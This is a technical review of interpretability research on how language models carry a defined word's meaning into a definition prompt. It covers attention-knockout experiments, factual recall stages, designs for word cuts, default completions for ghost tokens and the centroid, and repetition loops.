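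*Dissecting Recall* blocks a window of layers instead of a single one because information can leak past a cut in earlier layers. The researchers tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The two stages appeared at nearly every size, and wider windows caused larger drops. The exception was GPT-2 with a window of one layer, where blocking the relation words had no noticeable effect, probably because the last position takes in the relation over several layers and blocking one of them makes little difference.

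A large drop shows that the model relies on the direct edges in that window, even if other routes exist. A small drop is ambiguous, because the information may have arrived earlier or through other positions, or later layers may have compensated for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### Three steps from the subject to the answer

The blocking experiments show when the subject's information moves. To find out what that information consists of, the researchers applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token and listed the highest-scoring tokens. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the list for "Chromecast" included "device", "Audio", "video", "Wireless" and "HDMI", and the list for "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

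They turned this observation into a measure, the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and kept those that contained the subject's name in the text or a title, about 54 on average for the GPT-J prompts. They split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and very short tokens. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,073 tokens that probably have something to do with the subject. If $T$ is the set of the 50 tokens that a state favours most, then:

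$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower for the embeddings alone. In GPT-J, the rate was 11.5% for the average of a subject's token embeddings, and the best single token in each subject averaged 28.6%. So for these subjects, the embeddings contain some of the relevant knowledge, but the model adds much of it during the computation.

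The measure has two weaknesses. A token can appear in a paragraph about a subject without describing that subject, and the logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers. The researchers doubt that the lens's inaccuracy explains the trend, because the rate also climbed in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

From these and further experiments, they inferred three steps:

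1. Early layers enrich the state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject. MLPs do most of this work. Switching off the updates from ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88% on average, while switching off attention updates lowered it by less than 30%.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. The last position uses the relation to pick out the right fact from the subject's state, mostly through attention heads in the upper layers.

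For the third step, the researchers converted each attention layer's contribution to the last position into token probabilities. In GPT-J, at least one layer's contribution gave the model's answer the highest probability for 76.7% of the prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this share to 27.8%. The figures for GPT-2 were 68.2% and 30.2%.

Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent fact. When it put the answer first, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. Some heads also store links between subjects and answers in their parameters, such as one in GPT-2 that links "iPod" to "Apple". The researchers found a head with the right link for 39.3% of GPT-J's successful extractions. Blocking the subject removes such a head's input but not its stored links, so a cut can't show whether the information was in the word's state or in the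 head.

A definition could plausibly follow the same three steps. Early layers would enrich "hatred", the words "definition" and "would be" would pass information to the last position about what to retrieve, and upper layers would retrieve "feeling". The list for "Chromecast" even contains "device", a suitable category noun. But a definition requires a general description, whereas each of these prompts requires a particular fact. Nobody has measured an attributes rate for ordinary words in a definition prompt.

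### How much goes through other positions

The same study contains indirect evidence on relays, the positions that receive information about the subject and pass it on. The researchers measured the attributes rate at the position just after the subject, where a relay would be most likely. In the middle-to-upper layers, the rate was substantially lower there than at the subject's last token. That position did not hold a second copy of the enriched state, though it could still have held information in a form that the logit lens doesn't reveal.

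In another experiment, they replaced later states with copies of earlier ones before attention could use them. Replacing the subject's states this way lowered the share of prompts with successful extraction by up to 50%. Doing the same to the words around the subject, excluding the last position, had a weaker effect. Even when those words kept their states from the first layer of GPT-2, the share was about 59%, compared with 68.2% in the intact model. Extraction therefore depended little on what those words took in from the subject after layer 1.

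In that experiment, however, the last position could always attend directly to the subject. A relay that hardly mattered there may matter a good deal when the direct route is blocked. Extraction succeeded on 27.8% of GPT-J prompts after that route was blocked, which is compatible with this, though the model could have guessed some of those answers from the relation alone.

The usefulness of leaked information probably also depends on the layer where the leak happens. A token that attends to "hatred" in layer 1 receives little more than the word's embedding, while one that attends to it in layer 15 can also receive what the previous 14 layers have added. A cut that starts late may therefore let through more useful information than one that starts early, even if both cover the same number of layers. An early leak can still matter, because the MLPs at the token that receives the embedding may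 be able to look up the word's meaning.

In his comment under *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, Schulz assumed that the model attends directly to the defined word when it generates a condition. The factual experiments make this the natural first guess, but they measured only the first token after a short prompt. The condition comes several words into a definition, when more positions could relay information from the defined word.

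### The same cut in other models

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, repeated the blocking experiment on Mamba, a family of models that replace ordinary attention with a running memory. They wrote each layer's computation as a table with one entry for every pair of positions, which plays the role of the attention weights. In Mamba-1, the entry for reader $i$ and source $j$ is:

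$$M_{ij} = Q_i \, H_{ij} \, K_j$$

$Q_i$ and $K_j$ resemble a query and a key, and $H_{ij}$ describes how much of the memory survives between the two positions. Setting $M_{ij}$ to zero cuts the link between those two positions only. The same approach works in Mamba-2, whose layers are a form of linear attention. A noun cut is therefore possible in a model with a running memory, provided the experimenter changes the table of pairs rather than what a token writes to memory. In an earlier study of Mamba-1, Sharma and colleagues (2024) blocked a token from all later ones at once.

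Endy and colleagues used 672 COUNTERFACT prompts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly, with a window of nine layers. Blocking the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer in every model, including Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Llama 3 and a Mistral model, added as further examples of ordinary attention, showed the same pattern as GPT-2. The main finding about subjects therefore extends beyond GPT-2 and GPT-J, and it probably applies to several of the models in Watkins's survey, which included Mistral and Llama-like models.

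Other results varied more between models. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in its earliest layers, and the Mamba models in later ones. The strong effect of the first token also appeared in GPT-2 but not in the Mamba models. The cuts reduced the performance of the smallest models much more, perhaps because the nine-layer window covered 37.5% of their depth. Comparisons of definitions across model sizes should therefore match windows by share of layers as well as by number of layers.

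A cut can raise the probability of the correct answer, although cuts are usually expected to do harm. When the researchers stopped the last position of Mamba-1 from taking information from itself in the last nine layers, that probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They found this surprising and did not explain it. A rise in probability after a word is cut would also need an explanation before anyone took it as evidence that the model had ignored the word.

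### Words made of several tokens

When a word is split into several tokens, only the last token can combine all the pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which a model may split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", though none of these pieces means north or east.

*Dissecting Recall* tested how much the subject's last token matters in GPT-2 by letting the last position attend to only one subject token at a time. The prediction usually survived when that token was the subject's last, but with any other token the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100%. In GPT-J, blocking only the subject's last token reduced the share of prompts with a successful extraction from 76.7% to 41.1%. Blocking the whole subject reduced it to 27.8%, so the other tokens evidently contribute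 too.

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the state at the last token of a word or name retains information about the tokens that make it up. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a state from a given layer and predict the token at that position or at one shortly before it. At last tokens, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes for Llama-2-7b became worse around layer 10 at recovering both the current token and the earlier ones. This happened with COUNTERFACT subjects and with ordinary multi-token words such as "intermittent".

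The researchers suggest that the model converts a string of pieces into a single word-like unit, as if it had a second vocabulary of whole words. Linear probes stop detecting the pieces at roughly the enrichment stage described in *Dissecting Recall*, but the information may survive in a form these probes can't detect.

If a definition prompt produces the same conversion, what leaks depends on the layer. Before the conversion, a later token that attends to "astern" receives mostly information about that fragment, but in later layers it can receive the meaning of "northeastern". For a long word, a cut that covers the conversion and every layer above it should therefore block most of the word's meaning, even if the first few layers leak.

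The closing quotation mark in Watkins's prompt may be important in relaying information about the word to the last position. The last token of a word doesn't reliably show that the word is finished, since "hat" could be the start of a longer word. The quotation mark does show this, and it can attend to every token of the word, so it could be a useful place for a model to gather the word's meaning. It is unknown whether any model does this, and the factual results are of little help because most COUNTERFACT prompts have no such mark after the subject. An experimenter could test it by blocking the last position from attending to both the word and the quotation mark.

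### Drori's two heads and the stretched embeddings

In Drori's unchecked account, an early head marks the defined word by letting it attend to "definition", and a later head copies from the marked position to the last one without a relay. On this account, blocking the last position from attending to the word in the later head's layer should be enough to produce a generic definition.

Drori was trying to explain an experiment in which Watkins took ten words that GPT-J defined well and moved their embeddings towards the centroid or away from it. The embedding of "broccoli" is normally at a distance of about 1 from the centroid. GPT-J still described a vegetable at 145.3957, but at 145.4402 it wrote about a person who belongs to a group. For "transistor", the definition changed between 126.42 and 126.47. The abruptness proves little, because under greedy sampling a tiny change in the probabilities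 can change the first word and everything after it.

It is harder to explain why the change happens at all. Stretching the embedding barely alters its direction, so after rescaling, the first layer receives nearly the same input for "broccoli" at a distance of 100 as at 200. However, everything the model adds at that position, including Drori's mark, becomes smaller relative to the embedding.

The three steps of factual recall suggest another explanation. The early MLPs also enrich the word by adding to its state, and a very long embedding would swamp these additions too. The later head might then still find the word but receive an unenriched embedding. Attention weights could help distinguish the two explanations. If the mark has disappeared, the later head should attend less to the defined word as the embedding grows. If only the enrichment has disappeared, the weight could stay the same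 while the definition gets worse.

Another way to test the mark is to put a normal embedding of "broccoli" in the slot and stop the defined word from attending to "definition", while leaving every later position free to attend to the defined word. Drori's account predicts a generic definition. If GPT-J still describes a vegetable, the account may be wrong, but "of" or the opening quotation mark, which stand between "definition" and the slot, could also have passed on the fact that a definition is coming. The experimenter should therefore also block the defined word from attending to those two.

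### The leak through the written text

The routes described so far run through the model's internal states. Once the model starts writing the definition, the text it has written can also carry information about the defined word.

When Watkins moved the embedding of "Laos" about halfway to the centroid, GPT-J defined it as "a person who is not a member of the Lao People's Revolutionary Party (LPRP)". Most of this resembles the definitions of ghost tokens. After "a person who is not a member of the Lao People's", a model can continue with "Revolutionary Party" without access to the slot, because "Lao" has already brought the information about Laos into the text. If an experimenter cuts attention to the slot only at that point, the prediction will hardly change, and the model will seem not to use the defined word.

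The category noun can carry information in two ways. If the model wrote "vegetable" because "broccoli" was in the slot, the token itself narrows down the rest of the definition. The state the model computed at "vegetable" may also contain details that the noun does not express, such as the colour, because that position could attend to "broccoli". Running the text again with a wide cut removes the second kind of information but not the first, because the word "vegetable" is still there.

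For a fixed definition $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the total effect of a word cut is the sum of its effects on the individual tokens:

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{intact})}{p(y \mid \text{cut})} = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid \text{intact},\, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid \text{cut},\, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut lowers the probability of "Lao" from 0.2 to 0.0001 and that of "Party" from 0.99 to 0.98. The first token adds 7.6 to the sum and the second adds 0.01. Averaging over all the tokens would hide this difference, so it is better to report the effect on each token separately.

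The experimenter can measure how much the written text reveals about the defined word by keeping that text and putting a different word or a ghost token in the slot. If "Revolutionary" remains just as probable, the text is enough to predict it. The experimenter can prevent this leak by applying the cut before the model writes anything, so that it writes the whole definition without access to the word. Supplying the same opening for every defined word also works, because a fixed opening contains no information about any particular word.

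A related problem is that the noun cut can remove information about the defined word as well as the chance to copy the noun. In eggsyntax's example, the prompt supplies "a person who is not a" after "goy", so the wording contains no leak. But the position of "person" can still attend to "goy" and may pass information about it to the last position. Blocking attention to "person" would then remove some of that information, and "Jew" might become less probable even though the condition does come from "goy".

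An experimenter can check whether "person" relays information about "goy" by blocking "person", and every token between the two, from attending to "goy", while the last position can still attend to both words. If "Jew" stays as probable as before, the prediction doesn't depend on "person" as a relay. A ghost token largely avoids the problem, since the model has stored no information about it that "person" could relay.

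### A ladder of word cuts

It makes sense to run several word cuts, from the narrowest to the widest, because no single one is enough to answer every question. In the table, "later positions" means all positions after the defined word, including those of newly written tokens.

| Readers blocked from the word | Layers | What the cut excludes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | One window | Direct attention at that depth, for the first token of the definition | Direct attention in other layers, relays, all attention by newly written tokens |
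| Last position of the prompt | All | All direct attention for the first token | Relays, all attention by newly written tokens |
| Last position and every newly written token | All | All direct attention throughout the definition | Relays through the closing quotation mark, "would" and "be" |
| All later positions | A chosen layer and everything above it | Any departure of information from the word at or after that layer | Whatever left the word in lower layers |
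| All later positions | All | Every route through the model's internal states | The word's length in tokens, and any text written before the cut |

*Dissecting Recall* used the first of these cuts. Comparing the third with the last tests whether other tokens relay information about the word. If GPT-J still defines "hatred" correctly when only the last position and the new tokens lose access to the word, but fails when all later positions do, the three tokens in between must have passed on the information. To find how early this happens, the experimenter starts the fourth cut at the top layer and extends it downwards until the definition fails. This gives the depth by which enough information has left the word for GPT-J to define it.

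Wider cuts also disturb the rest of the computation more. Each token that is blocked from attending to the word shifts its attention to other tokens in every layer, and the altered states affect one another. Part of the damage from a wide cut may come from this disturbance rather than from the missing word. Narrow cuts cause less disturbance but leave more routes for information about the word to get through.

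Even the widest cut differs from deleting the word. Both rescale the remaining attention weights in the same way, but a cut leaves a gap between the positions of the two quotation marks, whereas deletion puts them side by side and may cause the tokenizer to merge them into one token. Both GPT-2 and GPT-J can respond to the gap, because GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the embeddings and GPT-J's attention scores depend on the distance between positions. A four-token word leaves a wider gap than a one-token word, so the model may define the two differently even though it has no other information about either.

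An experimenter can remove this difference by deleting the word while keeping the later tokens' original position numbers and leaving the quotation marks as separate tokens. The prediction should then match the one from the widest cut, apart from rounding.

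## What models write when the word is missing

When a wide cut hides the defined word completely, the model still writes something, and that text is its default completion. An experimenter needs to know the default in advance, because a definition that matches it is little evidence that the model used the word. No published study reports default completions under a word cut, but Watkins collected definitions from other prompts in which the word was absent or meaningless.

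### Empty quotation marks and the average embedding

The simplest such prompt leaves the quotation marks empty. Another puts the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings, between them. The table gives the greedy outputs that *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* lists for the two prompts. Dots at the start of a cell stand for "a person who is", and dots at the end show where the output is cut.

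| Model | Empty string | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | … a member of the public or a person who is a member … | … a member of a group of people who are members … |
| GPT-2-xl | … not a member of the clergy or a member of a religious order | … not a member of a particular group or class of people |
| GPT-J | … a member of a group of people who share a common characteristic or trait | … a member of a group |
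| Pythia 160m | … a member of a group of people who are not members … | … not a member of a political party, but who is a member … |
| Pythia 410m | … not a member of the family of the person … | not listed |
| Pythia 1b | … a member of a group of people who are all in the same place … | not listed |
| Pythia 2.8b | … not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | a thing that is not a thing |
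| Pythia 6.9b | not listed | a small, thin, and delicate piece of wood, bone, or metal … |
| Pythia 12b | … not a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | … a member of a group of people |
| OpenLLaMa 3b | … a member of a group or organization | not listed |
| OpenLLaMa 3b-v2 | … not a member of the group of people who are considered … | not listed |
| OpenLLaMa 7b | … a member of a particular group or organization | not listed |
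| OpenLLaMa 7b-v2 | … not a member of the clergy | not listed |
| StableLM 3b | … a member of a group or organization, especially a group of people … | not listed |

The post lists thirteen empty-string definitions under the theme of group membership, so the three missing models may have written something else. Of the thirteen, seven describe someone who is a member of something and six describe someone who is not. The same model can also give different results for the two prompts. For example, Pythia 2.8b writes about Mormons for the empty string and gives a self-contradictory definition for the centroid.

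The most striking case is "A person who is not a member of the clergy", because models from different developers produce it. OpenLLaMa 7b-v2 writes this exact phrase for the empty string, and GPT-2-xl writes a longer form. GPT-4 base, which a colleague of Watkins had access to, wrote it at temperature 0 in response to eleven differently worded prompts. Nine of the sixteen surveyed models also produced it from ghost tokens. The phrase is a good definition of "layman", so "layman" would be a poor test word, because a model could define it correctly without access to it.

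The default also depends on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 base wrote "to make a hole in something" after "According to my dictionary". GPT-J defined the centroid as a person who is not a member of a group when the prompt ended in "is", and as a person who is a member of a group when it ended in "would be". *Mapping the semantic void* reports that when the prompt began "According to the dictionary" and ended in "means", about 90% of GPT-J's definitions of ghost tokens close to the centroid were "'to be' or 'to become'". The experimenter should therefore measure the default with the same prompt as the test.

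### How the stand-ins differ

An empty string, a centroid and a ghost token all deprive the model of a word, but none of them is simply "no information".

| Stand-in | What the model receives | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Quotation marks with nothing between them | The pair may have a meaning of its own |
| Centroid | What all token embeddings have in common | It is a single vector, so it gives a single result |
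| Random ghost token | A random vector, with more or less of the common part | The random part can lead to specific content |
| Under-trained token | A real token that was rare in training | The model may have learned a little about it |
| Made-up word | Familiar pieces in a new combination | The pieces contain clues |
| Full word cut | A slot of the right length with its content hidden | The other attention weights grow |

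Watkins counts eight tokens in the GPT-4 version of the empty-string prompt, which leaves only one for the pair of quotation marks. Training probably shaped this token's embedding mostly through computer code, where the token stands for an empty piece of text. One commenter suggested that database queries, in which an empty string can match everything or nothing, might explain the definitions about membership. Nobody has tested this idea, but the merged token makes the empty string a less neutral baseline than it looks.

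The centroid isn't neutral either. In GPT-J it lies 1.718 from the origin, while real tokens lie about 1 from the centroid. The average squared length of a token embedding is therefore about $1.718^2 + 1^2 = 3.95$, and the part that all tokens share makes up three-quarters of it. For a ghost token in a random direction at distance $d$ from the centroid, the shared part makes up about

$$\frac{1.718^2}{1.718^2 + d^2}$$

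This is 75% at a distance of 1 but 3% at a distance of 10. A commenter on Watkins's post guessed that the shared direction might mean something like "a concept exists here". If so, the centroid and nearby ghost tokens would signal to the model that the slot holds a word, while distant ghost tokens would not.

Random ghost tokens sometimes produce varied and specific definitions. In GPT-J, Watkins found the greatest variety at distances of about 5 to 10, where definitions included small round objects, pieces of cloth, and a small, black, shiny body in the head of a mussel. At very large distances, GPT-J returned to definitions about group membership, but the output of GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models became nonsense, so ghost tokens at a normal distance are the safer choice.

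Under-trained tokens, often called glitch tokens, are useful when an experimenter can't insert vectors into the model. Watkins couldn't alter GPT-3's embeddings, so he prompted it to define tokens known to cause odd behaviour. GPT-3 defined " davidjl" as "a person who is not a Jew" and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round, ornament. These definitions resemble the ones GPT-J gave for ghost tokens, though GPT-3 may have learned something about each token from its few appearances in the training text.

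Whatever the stand-in, the text of a single definition is a crude measurement. Greedy sampling prints "person" whether its probability is 0.12 against 0.11 for "thing" or 0.90 against 0.01. Watkins dealt with this by drawing definition trees, which show the likely alternatives at each word and their probabilities. An experimenter can also average the probabilities over $n$ stand-ins $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

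$$p_0(y \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid u_i,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the definition already written and $y$ is a possible next token. The result is a baseline for scoring the definitions of real words. It makes sense to compute the baseline separately for each kind of stand-in, because it is not yet reliable if it varies a lot between them.

### From a correct definition to a generic one

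The stand-ins above contain no word. Watkins's experiment with " hatred" shows what happens between an intact word and no word. He subtracted $k$ times the embedding's component in the "first letter H" direction, and the table gives GPT-J's definition for each $k$. Setting $k = 1$ removes the component, and $k = 2$ reverses it.

| $k$ | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | a strong feeling of dislike or hostility |
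| 1 to 10 | the same, with "toward someone or something" added |
| 20 and 30 | a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something |
| 40 | a person who is not a member of a particular group |
| 60 | a period of time during which a person or thing is in a state … |
| 80 | a period of time … in a state of being in love |
| 100 | a person who is a member of a group of people who are not … |

The circular definition at 20 and 30 is useless to a reader, but it shows that the model still has information about the word, because "hatred" appears nowhere else in the prompt. The model can apparently still identify the word when it can no longer describe it. It is harder to tell whether "love" in the definition at 80 is a trace of "hatred" or just a likely ending for "in a state of being in".

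Traces of a word can also survive inside a default completion. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins stretched the embedding of " purple" away from the centroid. At a distance of 180, GPT-J still defined it as a colour. From 185 to about 300, GPT-J defined it as a person who belongs to a group "distinguished by a distinctive color, pattern, or other physical feature". The opening is the usual default, but the mention of colour probably comes from "purple", and a test of only the first few words would miss it.

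Mixing the embeddings of two real words can also produce generic text, or it can combine the words' meanings. Along the line from " London" to " transistor", GPT-J's definition changed from a city to people in authority over other people, and then to a circuit component. Between " Laos" and " trumpet", it described a trumpet-like instrument used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

### Why the same themes recur

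The commenter Adam Scherlis attributed much of the pattern to low-temperature sampling. In his account, "a person who is not a member" is vague enough to suit many definitions. "Church" and "Communist Party" are obvious continuations of "a member of the", and "England" is a likely continuation of "the Church of". Each step is reasonable given the one before, although the complete phrase is oddly specific. Scherlis also pointed out that Mormons ask people to use their church's full name, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which makes the rest of that name a common continuation of "members of the Church of".

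At temperature $T$, the sampling procedure raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}$$

A token that is twice as probable as its rival at temperature 1 is four times as probable at temperature 0.5 and about eight times at 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the more probable token, so even small differences in probability lead to fixed phrases.

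This answers one of Watkins's objections. He doubted that the training text could explain the many references to the Church of England, because the Roman Catholic Church is far larger but rarely appears. However, the references depend on what follows "a member of the Church of", and "Roman Catholic" doesn't fit there. "Member of the Communist Party" is likewise a set phrase, which Scherlis traced to the McCarthy era, so it can be a likely continuation even if the training text contains more about other parties.

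Scherlis predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a much more representative set of definitions. The post reports no results at that temperature, though some of the themes persisted in GPT-4 base at temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5. In one of these trials, the prompt supplied the opening "a person who is not a member of the Church". At temperature 0.5, over 30% of the outputs went on to name the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and almost all the rest named the Church of England. If the model makes this choice at a single token, a 30% share at temperature 0.5 would be about 40% at temperature 1, so the low temperature made the Latter-day Saints less common here. Low temperature may explain why the definitions are so uniform, but it can't fully explain why the Latter-day Saints appear in them.

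Other commenters suspected layer normalisation, the rescaling step that Drori's account also relies on. Watkins replied that the empty-string definitions ruled out any central role for it. His reply is sound for the themes, but the rescaling may still make the model lose information about "broccoli" and then write what it would write for any missing word.

Watkins wondered whether the outputs show how models organise concepts. In 2023 he described them as a crude ontology arranged in shells around the centroid, with general ideas such as group membership near the centre and specific objects further out. The themes of membership and non-membership reminded him of set theory. The similarity between models trained by different groups made the idea more attractive, but he presented it as speculation and offered no explanation.

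The same evidence has simpler explanations. Several commenters pointed out that random points in a high-dimensional space always fall into a thin shell around any reference point, so the shells are weak evidence about the model. Watkins also noted that dictionaries define nouns such as "toothbrush" and "giraffe" in the most common form, as an instance of a class. Models that learned from similar text would learn similar habits. One commenter tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, whose training text was mostly synthetic, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is only one output, but it fits the idea that the default reflects the training text. There is not yet a prediction from the conceptual explanation that would distinguish it from the training-text explanation.

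### The parts of the default

Scherlis's account starts with a model that has already written "a person who". To explain the opening as well, it helps to divide the token-level prior into parts. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which the final softmax turns into a probability. As a rough approximation:

$$z(y) = z_{\text{frequency}}(y) + z_{\text{template}}(y) + z_{\text{text}}(y) + z_{\text{word}}(y)$$

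The terms represent the token's overall frequency, the prompt's instructions, the definition so far, and the model's information about the defined word. Removing the last term leaves the default completion.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia 410m's predictions with the frequencies of tokens in its training text. The less confident the model was, the closer its predictions tended to be to those frequencies (correlation −0.63). They also found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A missing word should make the model less certain and so bring its prediction closer to the token frequencies.

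This doesn't always favor common tokens. One of the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined moves the prediction towards the true frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, because the model, on average, already predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Frequency alone also wouldn't produce "a person who is", since "the" is more common than "person" and the prompt has to make a noun likely.

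*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia 2.8b. It measures how much each attention head adds to the logits of possible answers, and splits that contribution according to the tokens the head attends to. Some heads, called subject heads, draw mostly on "Colosseum" and promote related answers such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads draw mostly on "country", which is part of the template, and promote many countries whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs also promote many answers of the right type. The model answers "Italy" because all of these sources add to its logit, even though most of them couldn't produce the answer alone.

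To check that relation heads don't depend on the subject, the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest heads with outputs from other prompts. Performance didn't fall on average. Preliminary results suggested that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

If definitions work the same way, a word cut removes all the input to the subject heads and part of the input to the mixed heads. The relation heads would still promote whatever usually follows "A typical definition of", such as "person", "thing" or "place". The cut model would then give similar probabilities to several nouns of the right type. Chughtai and colleagues studied facts that have one correct answer, whereas a definition can open in many acceptable ways, so the template may contribute more to definitions.

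In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined where the template's contribution builds up. They collected 200 possible answers for each relation, then measured at every layer what share of the 50 tokens favoured at the prompt's last token were on that list. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose until about layer 36 of 48. Switching off the MLPs at the last token reduced the share far more than switching off attention did.

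The model's correct answer was on the list for its relation for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model extracts the answer from this pool of relation-related words. But their prompts included the subject, and its information could also reach the last token, so the pool may not come from the relation alone. A word cut would separate the template's effect from the word's. If the pool of likely nouns at the end of a definition prompt stays much the same after the cut, the template is enough to create it.

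The text already written has more influence on the next word as it gets longer. The first word depends almost entirely on the template, but after "a member of the Church of", a few continuations share most of the probability. The template still has some influence at that point. In the GPT-4 trial with the supplied opening, the Latter-day Saints appeared only when the prompt used double quotation marks rather than single ones.

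### Generic answers despite stored knowledge

A model can also give a generic answer about a word it has learned about. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied how this can happen during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a narrower set of examples. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has learned about that person or take the shortcut of answering "actor", which is often right. They argue that training on little-known facts rewards the shortcut.

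They prove this in a simplified transformer with one layer and one head. Let $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(a)$ be the embeddings of the subject and the answer, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that produces the head's values. The salience of a fact measures how strongly the subject alone points to the right answer:

$$S = \phi(a)^\top W_V\, \phi(s)$$

In this construction, the model answers wrongly once the attention weight on the subject falls to $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant and $S$ measures how strongly the fact is stored. A better-stored fact therefore needs less attention. When the question's wording predicts the answer better than the subject does, each training step moves attention away from the subject. This affects every question of that type, whatever its subject.

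To test this in Llama-7B, the researchers built two training sets of true facts, one about well-known subjects and one about obscure ones. The answers in both were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They trained a model on each set, then tested both models on questions with different answers, where the shortcut would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject, an effect similar to a partial word cut.

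The sixteen models in Watkins's survey were base models, so fine-tuning can't explain their definitions. In a fine-tuned model, though, a generic definition may reflect low attention to the word rather than a lack of stored knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues did not test the effect of gradually weakening attention to the defined word, but the theory suggests that definitions of rare words should become generic before those of common ones.

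### Whether the model registers an unknown word

A model may write a generic definition even when its internal state marks the word as unusual. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for a sign of familiarity at the last token of a question, before the model had written any of the answer. The questions were similar to definition prompts: they asked in Polish for one sentence on who a person was or what a place was. The dataset contained 1,200 real names and 240 invented ones with similar numbers of tokens.

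In all four families of models, a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the model's internal state. In the two families with extra training on Polish text, the classifier's score also rose with the popularity of the name. Yet only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer at all. Qwen3-14B always answered confidently, but was correct only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of the names. A model can therefore encode that a name is unfamiliar without this affecting what it writes.

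In Gemma-4-12B, the signal did affect the answer. Brzezinka added varying amounts of a "familiarity direction" to the residual stream at one layer. Shifting the stream one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. This work extends a study by Ferrando and colleagues, which found features in Gemma 2 that recognise names and influence refusal.

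Models also differ in this way in English. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that some often answer "unknown" for obscure people while others always write a confident biography. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so they naturally write a fluent definition. There are exceptions, such as when Pythia 1b defined one ghost token as "I have no idea what you mean".

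Invented words are easy to produce for this kind of test. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by models, combines parts of existing names into new ones, such as the animal name "Penapis lusitanica". But "lusitanica" suggests Portugal, and the two-part Latin form suggests a species. A model could use these clues to write a plausible definition that differs from its default.

A familiarity classifier could also check a word cut. The experimenter would train it on definition prompts with real and invented words, then apply it at the last position with the cut in place. Under the widest cut, "hatred" and an invented word with the same number of tokens should get the same score. If their scores differ under a narrower cut, some information about the word has reached the last position, even if the model writes the same generic definition for both.

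## Why the category noun is repeated, and at what depth

A failed definition can contradict itself, break grammar or loop. "A person who is not a person" is a contradiction in perfect grammar. "A person who is not a and", an example that Schulz made up, breaks grammar. In a loop, the model writes the same string of tokens over and over. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give the exact condition, which is that from some token $T$ onwards, every token is the same as the one $n$ places later:

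$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

In one of their examples, the repeated string is "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes."

These failures probably have different causes. A contradiction needs only one repeated noun, while a loop repeats whole phrases. One can lead to the other, though. OpenLLaMa 3b-v2, for example, wrote "a person who is not a person" twice, joined by "or". Broken grammar after a cut would more likely mean the cut had damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

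### Repetition as a fallback

Schulz explains the contradiction by claiming that models have a basic tendency to repeat words and that information about the defined word normally overrides this tendency.

There is good evidence that language models tend to repeat themselves. Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut each to its first 50 characters. They had Pythia 1.4b continue each one for up to 300 tokens with greedy sampling, and the model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. In smaller samples, the figure was 98.9% for Pythia 70m and 83.1% for Pythia 6.9b. Mahaut and Franzon also cite Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who found that models fall back on repetition when uncertain, and that smaller models do so more.

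Pythia 70m fits poorly with Schulz's explanation. It looped more than the larger models, but Watkins lists no contradictory definition from it. A strong tendency to loop may therefore not be enough to produce the contradiction, though his list is only a selection.

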